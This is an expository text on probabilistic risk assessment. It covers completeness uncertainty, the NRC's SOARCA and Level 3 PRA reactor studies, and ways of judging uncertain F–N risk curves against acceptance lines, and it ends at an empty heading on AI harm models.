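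A finite list can still cover an infinite set if it is a partition. In *The Holistic Risk Analysis and Modelling (HoRAM) method*, Colombo defines a partition as an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive alternatives, whose probabilities must add up to 1. If each of the hospital's four boxes either works fully or fails in some way, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. One is s₀, and the other fifteen cover every departure from it.

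### What a complete partition leaves out

A complete partition is easy to make. "The tank works" and "the tank does not work" cover every case, but the hospital cannot use them to decide what to fix. Adding variables makes the partition more informative but does not guarantee that the variables are the right ones.

Suppose a bird dies in the hospital's tank. The pump, the float and the staff all work as planned, but the taps deliver contaminated water. This counts as success if s₀ is defined only by the amount of water. An analyst who notices the omission can add a fifth variable for water quality, which splits each of the 16 combinations in two. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after this change, so checking the total could not have revealed the omission.

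Colombo argues that people cannot construct complete partitions of large systems by hand, and that software should generate the scenarios. He also notes that fault trees omit scenarios that mix successes with failures, and that among the traditional methods only event trees can, in theory, guarantee completeness. A computer is better than a person at listing thousands of combinations without skipping any, but his software partitions only the variables that the analyst has identified, so it would also have omitted the dead bird.

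The stuck float is a different problem. The partition included it among the combinations with failed equipment before anyone had thought of it. Although the partition was complete, the estimate of how often the tank would run low without warning was too low by a factor of eleven. Similarly, the Zion analysts had listed the loss of cooling water but not the pump-seal leak that would follow.

In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell describes quantitative analysis as relying on "a complete set of known failure scenarios". Because the set is limited to known scenarios, this is a more modest claim than saying it includes every scenario that could occur.

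The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about what a risk analysis leaves out. It classes this uncertainty as epistemic, along with uncertainty about parameters and models. In draft guidance, the NRC gave two examples: phenomena that nobody has recognized, and factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method of assessing. The second kind is easier to handle because analysts can at least name what the study omits.

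Kaplan and Garrick would estimate a frequency for the missing scenarios, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to deal with them. A hospital that inspects its float every month doesn't need to know how often limescale jams it. Monitoring works well when a problem gives some warning or does little harm the first time, but it cannot help with a disaster that comes without warning.

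### When the argument is wrong

An "other" row allows for missing accidents but assumes that the analyst has treated the listed ones correctly. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a wider problem. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A a sound argument and ¬A a flawed one. Then:

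P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. This adds one in a million to the overall probability of catastrophe, making it about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. As evidence of calculation errors, Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of working spreadsheets.

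Ord and colleagues used retractions of biomedical papers to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One study calculated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues regard this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, though they allow that the rate may be lower in the hard sciences.

The result depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe when the argument is flawed, which is much harder to estimate. If this probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall probability is only about two in a billion. Many flaws are harmless, including the one in one of the paper's own cases.

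Physicists had estimated a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, would create a form of matter able to convert the whole Earth into the same form. Their argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The physicists had taken the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and concluded that the risk was less than 10⁻¹² a year, so fixing the flaw did not raise the estimate.

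A flaw in the analysis could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The correction therefore matters most at the far right of a risk curve, where the calculated frequencies are lowest. Suppose an analysis has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that the frequency of some accident would then be 10⁻⁵ a year. This adds 10⁻⁷ a year, which is negligible beside a calculated frequency of 10⁻⁴ but a hundred times one of 10⁻⁹.

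Independent arguments can reduce the problem. A 2008 study gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful accelerator near Geneva, would not create a dangerous black hole. First, any black holes would decay quickly. Second, if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge that would have made those created by cosmic rays dangerous too. Third, stable and neutral black holes would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

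If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the probability that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if one flaw in ten affects all three, that probability is about one in a thousand. The same difficulty arises with the three control rods in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and having a "red" team try to demonstrate a risk while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. The red team's task closely resembles anticipatory failure determination, applied to both the accident and the argument about it.

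Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves can include the possibility of a flawed analysis by giving some probability to much higher curves. A probability of only 1% can raise the mean a great deal while hardly moving the 95th percentile, as the few very high samples did at Surry.

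## Reactor risk studies from 2012 to 2026

After NUREG-1150, the NRC did not begin another full risk study of a nuclear plant for about twenty years. It first examined a few severe accidents in more detail in the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) project. In 2011, its commissioners ordered a new full study, the Level 3 PRA project. SOARCA's analysts ran nearly all the calculations needed for a family of curves showing the harm from one accident, but they published mostly averages.

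### One average per accident

The first SOARCA results, from 2012, covered Peach Bottom and Surry, two of the plants in NUREG-1150. The analysts assumed that an accident had happened, chose a best estimate for each input, calculated the harm in many weather trials and reported the mean. Ghosh, Mattie and colleagues (2014) write in *SOARCA Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Long-Term Station Blackout Uncertainty Analysis* that weather was the only uncertainty included in these results. A single mean does not show how much worse the accident would be in bad weather or how reliable the inputs are.

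Sandia's analysts had already planned a follow-up on the uncertain inputs. In *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Project* (2010), Mattie, Kalinich and Burns began with Kaplan and Garrick's three questions and added a fourth: "How much confidence exists in the answers to the first three questions?" They treated weather under the first two questions and uncertain inputs under the fourth, which is the distinction between Kaplan and Garrick's level 1 and level 2 definitions of risk.

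Mattie and colleagues then had to choose the order of the calculation. With an "inner weather loop", the analyst runs all the weather trials for one set of inputs before moving on to the next, while with an "outer" loop the analyst fixes the weather first and varies the inputs. They recommended the inner loop because it allowed direct comparison with the published best estimates and showed the effect of the inputs more clearly. They thought it would not be useful to know the expected harm from an accident during, say, a February snowstorm, since nobody can know the weather in advance.

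They also recommended studying only one accident. The NRC wanted results before public meetings planned for January 2011, so there was too little time to cover every scenario or formally question many experts.

### The Peach Bottom runs

The analysts chose a long blackout at Peach Bottom, in which the plant loses all AC power and its batteries eventually run down. One computer program simulated the accident inside the plant, using 21 uncertain inputs. Another simulated the spread of radioactive material and its effects on people, using another 350 uncertain inputs in 20 groups. Of the 900 runs of the first program, 865 finished and 35 failed for numerical reasons. The analysts had expected some failures, so they used simple random sampling for this stage. Discarding runs from a Latin hypercube sample would have left some slices of the inputs' distributions empty.

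Each of the 865 releases then went through 984 weather trials. The results are the average resident's risk of dying of cancer because of the accident, assuming it happens:

| Result, averaged over weather | Within 10 miles | Within 50 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Median | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 95th percentile | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
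| Base case, with one value for each input | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The NRC estimated that this accident would happen about 3 times in a million reactor-years. The mean risk for someone living within 50 miles is therefore about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

The base case within 50 miles is less than a third of the mean, mostly because of one valve that opens and closes repeatedly to relieve pressure in the reactor. In the 2012 best estimate, the valve stuck open early, which usually leads to a smaller release. In most of the sampled runs it worked for longer, and in some of these a steam pipe then ruptured, so radioactive material bypassed a pool of water that would have trapped much of it. Ghosh and colleagues describe the data behind the two most important inputs here as "sparse to non-existent". They trusted the range of results more than the relative likelihoods within it, so the percentiles in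 the table are less reliable than they look.

Sampling added little error. In a companion paper, Sallaberry, Osborn and colleagues (2014) repeated the consequence calculations with three separate samples of 1,000. The weather distributions differed by about 1% on average and by 8.5% at most.

The analysts held the accident frequency fixed. If its 95th percentile were 25 times its 5th, as with the accident frequencies in the *Reactor Safety Study*, the same ratio for the yearly cancer risk would grow from about 14 to about 64, assuming independent log-normal distributions.

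### Early deaths

The 2012 study had estimated no risk of early death from this accident. When the analysts varied the inputs, 13% of the 865 runs gave a risk above zero somewhere near the plant. In those runs, early deaths occurred in only a small share of the weather trials.

The mean therefore lies above the 95th percentile, as it did at Surry. Within 3 miles of the plant, the mean risk of early death per accident is 6 × 10⁻⁸, while the 95th percentile is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, less than a hundredth of the mean. Within 5 miles, the mean is above zero even though the 95th percentile is zero.

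All these risks are very small. For the nearest residents who don't evacuate, the risk is around 10⁻¹² a year after accounting for the frequency of the accident. Ghosh and colleagues advise caution about any estimate below 10⁻⁷ a year, because events outside the study could matter more.

### What averaging over weather removes

A second companion paper, by Bixler, Osborn and colleagues (2014), separated the sources of uncertainty in the cancer risk within 50 miles. They measured each by the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th:

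| What varies | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The release from the plant | about 8 |
| Other uncertain inputs, such as how fast particles settle | about 6 |
| Both of these, averaged over weather | about 14 |
| Weather alone | 9 to 11 |
| Everything together | about 42 |

The release of caesium, the main source of long-term cancer risk, varied by a factor of 18. This risk varied less because larger releases lead to more relocation and decontamination, and people cannot return home until radiation falls below a set level.

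The ratio of 14 measures the analysts' uncertainty about the average harm over many such accidents. The ratio of 42 measures their uncertainty about the harm from a single accident, when the weather could be good or bad. Averaging over weather therefore removes a spread almost as large as the one that remains.

Bixler and colleagues got the ratio of 42 by merging all the runs and weather trials into one curve. Merging restores the effect of weather but mixes it with lack of knowledge, so a reader cannot tell how much of the spread further research could remove.

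One might hope to recover the family by using both displays, but even together they don't determine it. Suppose an analyst has two equally credible models of an accident, and there are four equally common kinds of weather:

| | Deaths predicted by model 1 | Deaths predicted by model 2 | Chance of 60 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family | 0, 30, 50, 60 | 10, 20, 40, 70 | 1/4 under both models |
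| Second family | 0, 10, 60, 70 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1/2 under model 1, zero under model 2 |

In both families, every model averages 35 deaths and the merged list contains the same eight numbers. But the difference between the families matters to a hospital that can treat only 50 casualties, because in the second family a better model could show that the hospital's capacity is always enough.

Each display can answer some questions about an accident but not others:

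| Display | Average harm | Chance that one accident exceeds a given harm | Uncertainty about the average | Uncertainty about that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average over weather, 2012 | Yes, for one set of inputs | No | No | No |
| 865 averages over weather | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One merged curve | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Full family | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The merged curve is the mean curve of the family. The same simulations could have produced the full family, because each of the 865 sets of inputs already had results for 984 weather trials. The 2010 plan included a formula for the complete weather curve of each sample. Bixler and colleagues plotted three such curves, for a low, a medium and a high release, with the other inputs fixed. These come closest to Kaplan and Garrick's family, although they assume the accident has happened.

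### Chance treated as ignorance at Sequoyah

Bixler, Dennis and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same design in *Sequoyah SOARCA Uncertainty Analysis of a STSBO Accident*, a later analysis of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. They studied a faster blackout caused by an earthquake, with 567 runs and 1,031 weather trials, and again reported risks averaged over weather.

Within 10 miles of Sequoyah, the mean cancer risk per accident was 8 × 10⁻⁵, and the 95th percentile was about 17,000 times the 5th. At Peach Bottom the ratio was about 13. Sequoyah's ratio was so large because the 5th percentile falls among the roughly 13% of runs in which the containment held for the whole 72-hour simulation and almost nothing escaped. If the containment had held in only 3% of all runs, the 5th percentile would have fallen among runs with a much larger release, and the ratio would have been far smaller. The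 difference between the plants therefore does not mean that the analysts knew a thousand times less about Sequoyah. The study's plot of the whole distribution shows the two groups of runs clearly.

The Sequoyah analysts also treated every uncertain input except weather as epistemic, although they acknowledged that a few were aleatory. The most influential input for cancer risk was the time since the reactor's last refuelling, because used fuel contains more radioactive material. The analysts used values of 6, 200 and 525 days. An accident could happen at any time between refuellings, so this input is a matter of chance, like the weather, and no research on the plant would reduce its effect.

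The timing should therefore affect the shape of each curve in a family of risk curves. Treating it as an epistemic input instead makes the curves differ from each other more than the analysts' knowledge warrants. The 2010 plan allowed this kind of treatment for some inputs, for "analytic convenience". The treatment leaves the overall mean unchanged, but not all of the range at Sequoyah reflects a lack of knowledge.

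### The Level 3 PRA project

Analysts divide a nuclear PRA into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged, Level 2 what radioactive material would escape, and Level 3 the harm to people. The Level 3 PRA project covers all three levels for two nearly identical reactors and their used fuel at an unnamed site. The owner volunteered the information, which describes the plant as it was in 2012. The NRC (2022) warned that it would be inappropriate to use the reports to assess the risk from that plant. The Zion analysts had missed the failure of coolant pump seals. The project's main results leave out improved seals and portable emergency equipment, but separate estimates include both.

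*NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports that the NRC had published draft reports on every part of the project by July 2026. Some of the project's results include epistemic uncertainty. The NRC's data tables give uncertainty distributions for the probabilities of individual failures. Ball's volume on fires, earthquakes and high winds, in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, gives uncertainty results for the frequency of each release category, separately for each hazard.

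These are probabilities of frequencies, as in Kaplan and Garrick's level 2 triplets. But a reader can't build a family of curves from the separate category distributions alone because, as with scenarios B and C earlier, the distributions don't show which errors the categories share.

For accidents that damage both reactors, Cooper and Kuritzky give single values without ranges. Earlier NRC studies had not covered such accidents, though Garrick's firm had considered two reactors in its 1983 study of Seabrook, where the second was never built. Interest grew after the accident at Fukushima in 2011. Earthquakes account for 53% of the estimated total:

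| Ground shaking | Earthquakes per year | Chance of damage to both cores | Damage to both cores, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 g | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.005% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.3–0.5 g | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5–0.7 g | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.7–0.9 g | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 14% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9–1.1 g | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 47% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.1–1.5 g | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
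| 1.5–2.5 g | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 94% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Over 2.5 g | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 100% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

(A year here means a year of reactor operation. The percentages are the last column divided by the second.)

The last column adds up to 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about once in 146,000 years. Over 80% of this comes from shaking between 0.7 and 1.5 g, because weaker earthquakes rarely damage both reactors and stronger ones are very rare. With all other causes included, the frequency of core damage at both reactors is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is about a tenth of the single-reactor frequency, 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, but some 800 times what an analyst would get by treating the reactors as independent and squaring that frequency.

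These results depend on how closely failures at one reactor go with failures at the other. For each combination of failures that damages the first reactor, Cooper and Kuritzky calculate:

frequency of damage to both = f × (c + q − cq)

Here f is the frequency with which an event affecting both reactors leads to that combination at the first reactor. The coupling factor c is the chance that the second reactor suffers the linked failure too, and q is the chance that its core is damaged independently. They set c at 0.2 for most common-cause failures and at 1 for many earthquake failures. They considered the earthquake assumption conservative, but preliminary calculations suggested it did not inflate the result much.

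If f is 10⁻⁶ a year, q is 0.001 and c is 0.2, the frequency of damage to both cores is 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If c ranges from 0.02 to 0.5, that frequency ranges from 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ a year, a factor of about 24.

Cooper and Kuritzky said they used this simplified method because the NRC's software handles very large models poorly, results for single reactors were already available, and the two reactors had few links. They also argued that there was too little evidence about common-cause failures and earthquake damage across two reactors to justify a more demanding method. That is a good reason to keep the calculation simple, but a distribution for c would take little work to add, and it matters most when there is so little evidence for any single value.

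## Judging an uncertain risk curve against an acceptance line

An acceptance line sets the highest frequency a regulator will allow at each size of harm. If the regulator knew a plant's exact risk curve, it could check whether the curve stayed below the line. With a family of curves, some may cross the line while others don't, so the regulator also needs a rule for deciding whether the plant passes.

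### Three possible tests

The mean test requires the mean curve to stay below the line, and the percentile test requires the same of a chosen percentile curve. If a plant passes using the 90th percentile curve, there is at least a 90% chance that its true curve is below the line at each size taken separately. The whole-curve test requires a stated probability that the true curve is below the line at every size at once.

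The three crossing curves from earlier, A, B and C, show how much the choice matters. They represent three equally probable theories about a plant where every accident kills either 10 people or 1,000. Suppose the acceptance line is F = 0.05/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths. The line allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 200 years, and one with 1,000 or more once in 20,000 years. Each curve is flat between 10 and 1,000 deaths while the line keeps falling, so a curve below the line at those two sizes is below it everywhere.

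Dividing each frequency by the limit at that size gives a ratio, and any ratio above 1 is a violation:

| Curve | Ratio at 10 deaths | Ratio at 1,000 deaths | Below the line everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 | No |
| B | 0.2 | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.02 | 2 | No |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 90th percentile | 2 | 2 | No |

The plant passes the mean test, and it passes the percentile test if the regulator chose the median. At 10 deaths it exceeds the limit only under theory A, and at 1,000 deaths only under theory C, so the chance of compliance is two in three at each size. But it complies at both sizes only under theory B, so the chance that the whole curve complies is one in three. The median curve is below the line by a factor of five, although the curves for A and C each exceed the line by a factor of two.

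The whole-curve probability is easy to calculate from a large sample of curves. The analyst finds the largest ratio on each curve, then calculates the share of curves where that ratio is 1 or less. With the 200 curves for Surry, this would need no further runs of the accident model.

Percentile curves alone are enough to find a lower limit on the chance that a plant complies at every size, because the chance of a violation at one or more sizes is at most the sum of the chances at each size. If a plant has a 99% chance of complying at each of ten sizes, it has at least a 90% chance of complying at all ten. For A, B and C, the same rule gives a lower limit of 1 − 1/3 − 1/3, or one in three, which is the exact chance because no theory crosses the line at both sizes.

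### Choosing a test

The mean test suits a regulator who wants to limit the chance of an accident next year, because the mean frequency is that chance. The percentile test suits someone who cares about a single size of harm, such as a hospital planning for accidents with 1,000 casualties. The whole-curve test is the right one for a claim that a plant's long-run frequencies are within the limits, which is what many people would take "this plant complies" to mean.

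Percentile and whole-curve tests do not account for how far a curve is above the line. Suppose theory C predicted an accident with 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000. The median curve would not change, and the chance of full compliance would still be one in three, but the mean curve would rise to almost seven times the limit at 1,000 deaths.

The tests also react differently to new evidence. Suppose a study will show that one of the three theories is wrong, is equally likely to eliminate any of them, and will leave the other two equally probable:

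| Theory eliminated | Mean curve's ratio at 10 deaths | Mean curve's ratio at 1,000 deaths | Chance that the whole curve complies | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1/3 | 0.074 |
| A | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1/2 | 0.055 |
| B | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.105 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.11 | 1/2 | 0.060 |

The plant passes the mean test today, but it will fail after the study whatever the study finds. Eliminating A pushes the mean curve over the line even though it lowers expected deaths by a quarter. An owner who understood this would have a good reason not to pay for the study.

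A study can't be certain to make things worse under a limit on expected deaths or a required probability that the whole curve complies, because in both of those columns the average of the three possible results equals the present value. The mean frequency at each size also averages to its present value, but the mean test uses the largest ratio on the curve, and this maximum can rise in every case.

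Medians have a different problem, because they can discourage owners from seeking better evidence. At 10 deaths the median frequency is 10⁻³ a year. If research revealed the true theory, the frequency would turn out to be 10⁻², 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴, which averages 3.7 × 10⁻³. An owner who passes using the median should therefore expect better evidence to raise the figure, at least when the possible frequencies are skewed like this. A strict whole-curve test encourages research instead. If the regulator required 90% confidence, this plant would fail today, and the owner could pass only by finding evidence for B.

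### How the NRC uses means

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) mostly uses the mean. The NRC (1999) explained that its safety goals account for uncertainty implicitly, because they apply to the mean of a probability distribution. The goals limit the risks of early death and fatal cancer near a plant. They are not legally binding, and the NRC has described the policy statement that contains them as "not a regulation", although the statement influenced many of the agency's decisions.

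For routine decisions, the NRC uses simpler objectives of 10⁻⁴ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ a year for a large early release. Each limits a single frequency, so there are no curves to cross, and a percentile test would be the same as a whole-curve test. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, cites recent accident studies, including SOARCA, as evidence of significant margins between these objectives and the health goals. So a plant slightly above the core damage objective could still be well within the health goals.

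Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to an existing plant, such as testing a pump less often. It compares the plant's core damage frequency and the increase from the proposed change with a chart of acceptable values, and does the same for large early releases. The detailed advice on uncertainty is in NUREG-1855. In its present version, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) recommend means for these comparisons because most of the NRC's guidelines already use them and because the mean reflects the spread of the distribution. They also acknowledge that no single number captures the whole distribution.

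Drouin and colleagues cite a 1997 NRC staff paper which found that the mean in a typical reactor study falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. A plant whose mean is exactly at the limit therefore has a 20% to 30% chance of being above it. For a log-normal distribution, a mean between those percentiles corresponds to a 95th percentile about six to sixteen times the median. The level of confidence that such a plant meets the limit depends on how uncertain its study is, and was not chosen by the regulator.

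The mean itself can be wrong if its calculation ignores errors that similar components share, as with the two generators discussed earlier. NUREG-1855 calls this link the state-of-knowledge correlation and tells analysts to use the same sampled value, in each run, for all components estimated from the same records. Suppose a core melt requires two valves estimated this way to fail, and the 95th percentile of their shared failure probability is ten times the median. If the distribution is log-normal, squaring the mean understates the chance of losing both valves by a factor of about seven, which is easily enough to make a plant that fails the acceptance test appear to pass.

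The American standard for risk studies has three categories, and the lowest requires only a single best estimate with a rough interval around it. Drouin and colleagues call this problematic where a guideline requires a mean, since the best estimate may not be the mean.

Even a correctly calculated mean covers only the uncertainties in the model. For the main assumptions outside it, the 1997 staff paper recommended repeating the calculation with alternative models to see how the result changes. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) want assessors to also include the chance that the whole assessment is wrong, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX and at Fukushima. Including even a small chance of this could make a plant fail the mean test but still pass at the 95th percentile.

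### The target for advanced reactors

Core damage is a poor measure for some new reactor designs, such as those whose fuel is already molten. NEI's *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), an industry guide usually known as NEI 18-04, belongs to an effort to license such reactors using the frequency and consequences of accidents instead. The consequence is the radiation dose that a person would receive over 30 days at the boundary of the exclusion area around the plant. Lee, Jin and Heo (2026), in *Automated F-C Curve Generation*, list the five points that define the target:

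| Frequency per year | Dose (rem) | Basis | Frequency × dose (rem per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Annual exposure limit | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | Same risk as the point above | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | No need for an emergency response off site | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 25 | Dose limit for accidents the plant must be designed to withstand | 0.0025 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 750 | NRC goal for early deaths | 0.000375 |

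The last column shows that the target is stricter for severe accidents. The expected dose allowed from an event at the 750 rem point is less than 1/250 of that allowed from one at the 0.1 rem point.

As with Farmer's line, each accident sequence is a separate point on this chart, so the method also compares the plant's total risk with a set of cumulative targets. Lee and colleagues explain that designers treat a sequence near or above the line as "risk-significant", which affects how they classify the plant's equipment and judge its layers of protection. Such a sequence does not lead to automatic rejection.

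A sequence's position on the chart can depend on how the analyst handles a variable dose. Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 years and gives a dose of 5 rem in good weather and 45 rem in bad weather, and the two are equally common. At its mean dose of 25 rem, the accident is exactly on the target. If the analyst splits it by weather into two sequences, each happens once in 20,000 years. Assuming the target is a straight line between its last two points on the logarithmic chart, its limit for 45 rem is about once in 25,000 years, so the bad-weather sequence is above the target.

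The NRC endorsed NEI 18-04 in Regulatory Guide 1.233 in 2020, so applicants may use the method but don't have to. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, notes that those who use it must still meet the older reactor rules or ask for exemptions. The NRC's staff later proposed making the health goals a binding requirement in Part 53, a new set of licensing rules. Applicants had never before had to show that a plant met these goals, and the commissioners rejected the proposal in their votes on the draft. White thought the requirement too prescriptive because it would in effect have forced every applicant to produce a detailed PRA. His organization, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had proposed alternative rules to the staff.

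The final version of Part 53 appeared on 30 March 2026, according to a correction notice from the NRC (2026). Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as optional and gives 29 April as its effective date. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists Regulatory Guide 1.233 as one of Part 53's forerunners. NEI 18-04 remains in use alongside the new rules. In June the NRC (2026) announced Regulatory Guide 1.261, which explains how to evaluate later changes to a plant's design and covers plants licensed with the NEI method.

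### Evans and Verlander's objection

Many governments regulate accidents that could kill a group of people by setting an acceptance line for F–N curves, which are risk curves that measure harm by the number of deaths, N. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, even when the curve is known exactly. They recommended minimizing the average harm from accidents instead.

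A regulator who compares a curve with a line judges the plant only by its largest ratio of curve to line. For plant A, that ratio is 2, at 10 deaths. If the owner eliminated every accident that kills 1,000 people, the ratio would fall only to 1.998, and the regulator would give almost no credit for the improvement.

A single ratio also says little about total harm. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, compares curves that all just meet the line F = 0.01/N. If a plant has accidents of only one size, it can average at most 0.01 deaths a year, whatever that size is. But a curve can also touch the line at every whole number of deaths. Expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over all values of N, since an accident that kills 50 people counts once at each size from 1 to 50. If the largest accident kills 1,000 people, the sum is:

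0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075

The two plants are equally acceptable by the line, but their expected deaths differ by a factor of 7.5. A plant that crosses the line can also have fewer expected deaths than one that doesn't. A plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people once in 83,000 years is 20% over the limit but averages 0.012 deaths a year, less than a sixth of the average for the plant that touches the line everywhere.

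The charge of inconsistency concerns how a regulator judges two plants together. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the line F = 1/N. One plant has an accident that kills 10 people once in 10 years, and the other has one that kills 100 people once in 100 years. Each plant is exactly on the line, so together they should be exactly on a line twice as high, 2/N. But the combined frequency of accidents killing 10 or more people is 0.11 a year, and the doubled line allows 0.2. At 100 deaths, the combined frequency is 0.01 and the limit is 0.02. The pair's highest ratio of frequency to limit is therefore 0.55, which makes the pair appear well within the limit.

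This lets owners get around the line by combining plants into a single project. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each plant would fail on its own, but the pair would pass as one project because its largest ratio would be 0.825. If the regulator kept the original line for the combined site, the original two plants would pass separately but fail together, because their combined frequency of 0.11 exceeds the 0.1 allowed at 10 deaths. Expected deaths avoid this problem because they add: each original plant averages one death a year, and together they average two.

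The result in the earlier study of theories A, B and C has the same mathematical cause. Averaging theories whose worst points are at different sizes of harm lowers the largest ratio, just as combining the two plants does.

### Replies and alternatives

A defender of F–N lines could reject the doubled line because a government might want to limit how often a disaster strikes a region, regardless of how many plants the region has. It would then apply one line to the whole region. This is a coherent aim, and it removes the inconsistency as long as the regulator never judges plants individually. In practice, regulators usually have to decide on one application at a time, so they would need a way to divide the region's allowance between plants.

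Another reply is that the line is only one part of the decision. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes a proposal to combine three criteria: a limit on the risk to any individual, a limit on accidents with many deaths, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of further safety measures. Many regulators use two limits instead of one. In the version that Risktec, a consultancy, describes, risks above the upper limit are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and those below the lower limit need no further reduction. In between, the owner must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under such a system, improvements count even if they leave the largest ratio unchanged. It also partly answers Kaplan and Garrick's complaint that no risk is acceptable apart from its benefits and alternatives. But whether two plants meet the upper limit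 can still depend on whether they are considered separately or together.

A regulator may also think that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. Evans and Verlander's method can reflect this by giving large accidents extra weight in the average harm. Regulators who use F–N lines sometimes do the same with a steeper line, such as F = k/N², under which accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Høj calculated what such a line implies if preventing a single death is worth 7 million Swiss francs. For an accident with 100 deaths, it adds about 69 billion francs to the value of the deaths themselves. With N³ in place of N² and 1,000 deaths, it adds 7,000 trillion francs, at least seventy times the yearly output of the world economy. He recommends estimating the indirect effects of large accidents explicitly instead of including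 them through the slope of a line.

Minimizing average harm leaves uncertainty about the curve unaddressed. In *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, Bedford (2013) examined a set of harm measures, used by researchers since the mid-1970s, with one adjustable parameter meant to represent aversion to risk. He showed that the parameter represents aversion to disasters and is insensitive to epistemic uncertainty about accident frequencies. By such a measure, a plant described by the family of curves A, B and C is exactly as bad as one known to have their mean curve.

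Bedford proposed a measure that does respond to that uncertainty, with one parameter for aversion to disasters and another for aversion to risk. A simple calculation, though not his formula, illustrates the idea. An analyst could square the expected deaths under A, B and C, average the squares and take the square root. The result is 0.086 deaths a year, compared with the ordinary average of 0.074. A regulator using this measure would prefer a plant with a known average of 0.08 deaths a year to the uncertain one.

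## Quantitative models of AI harm, 2024 to 2026

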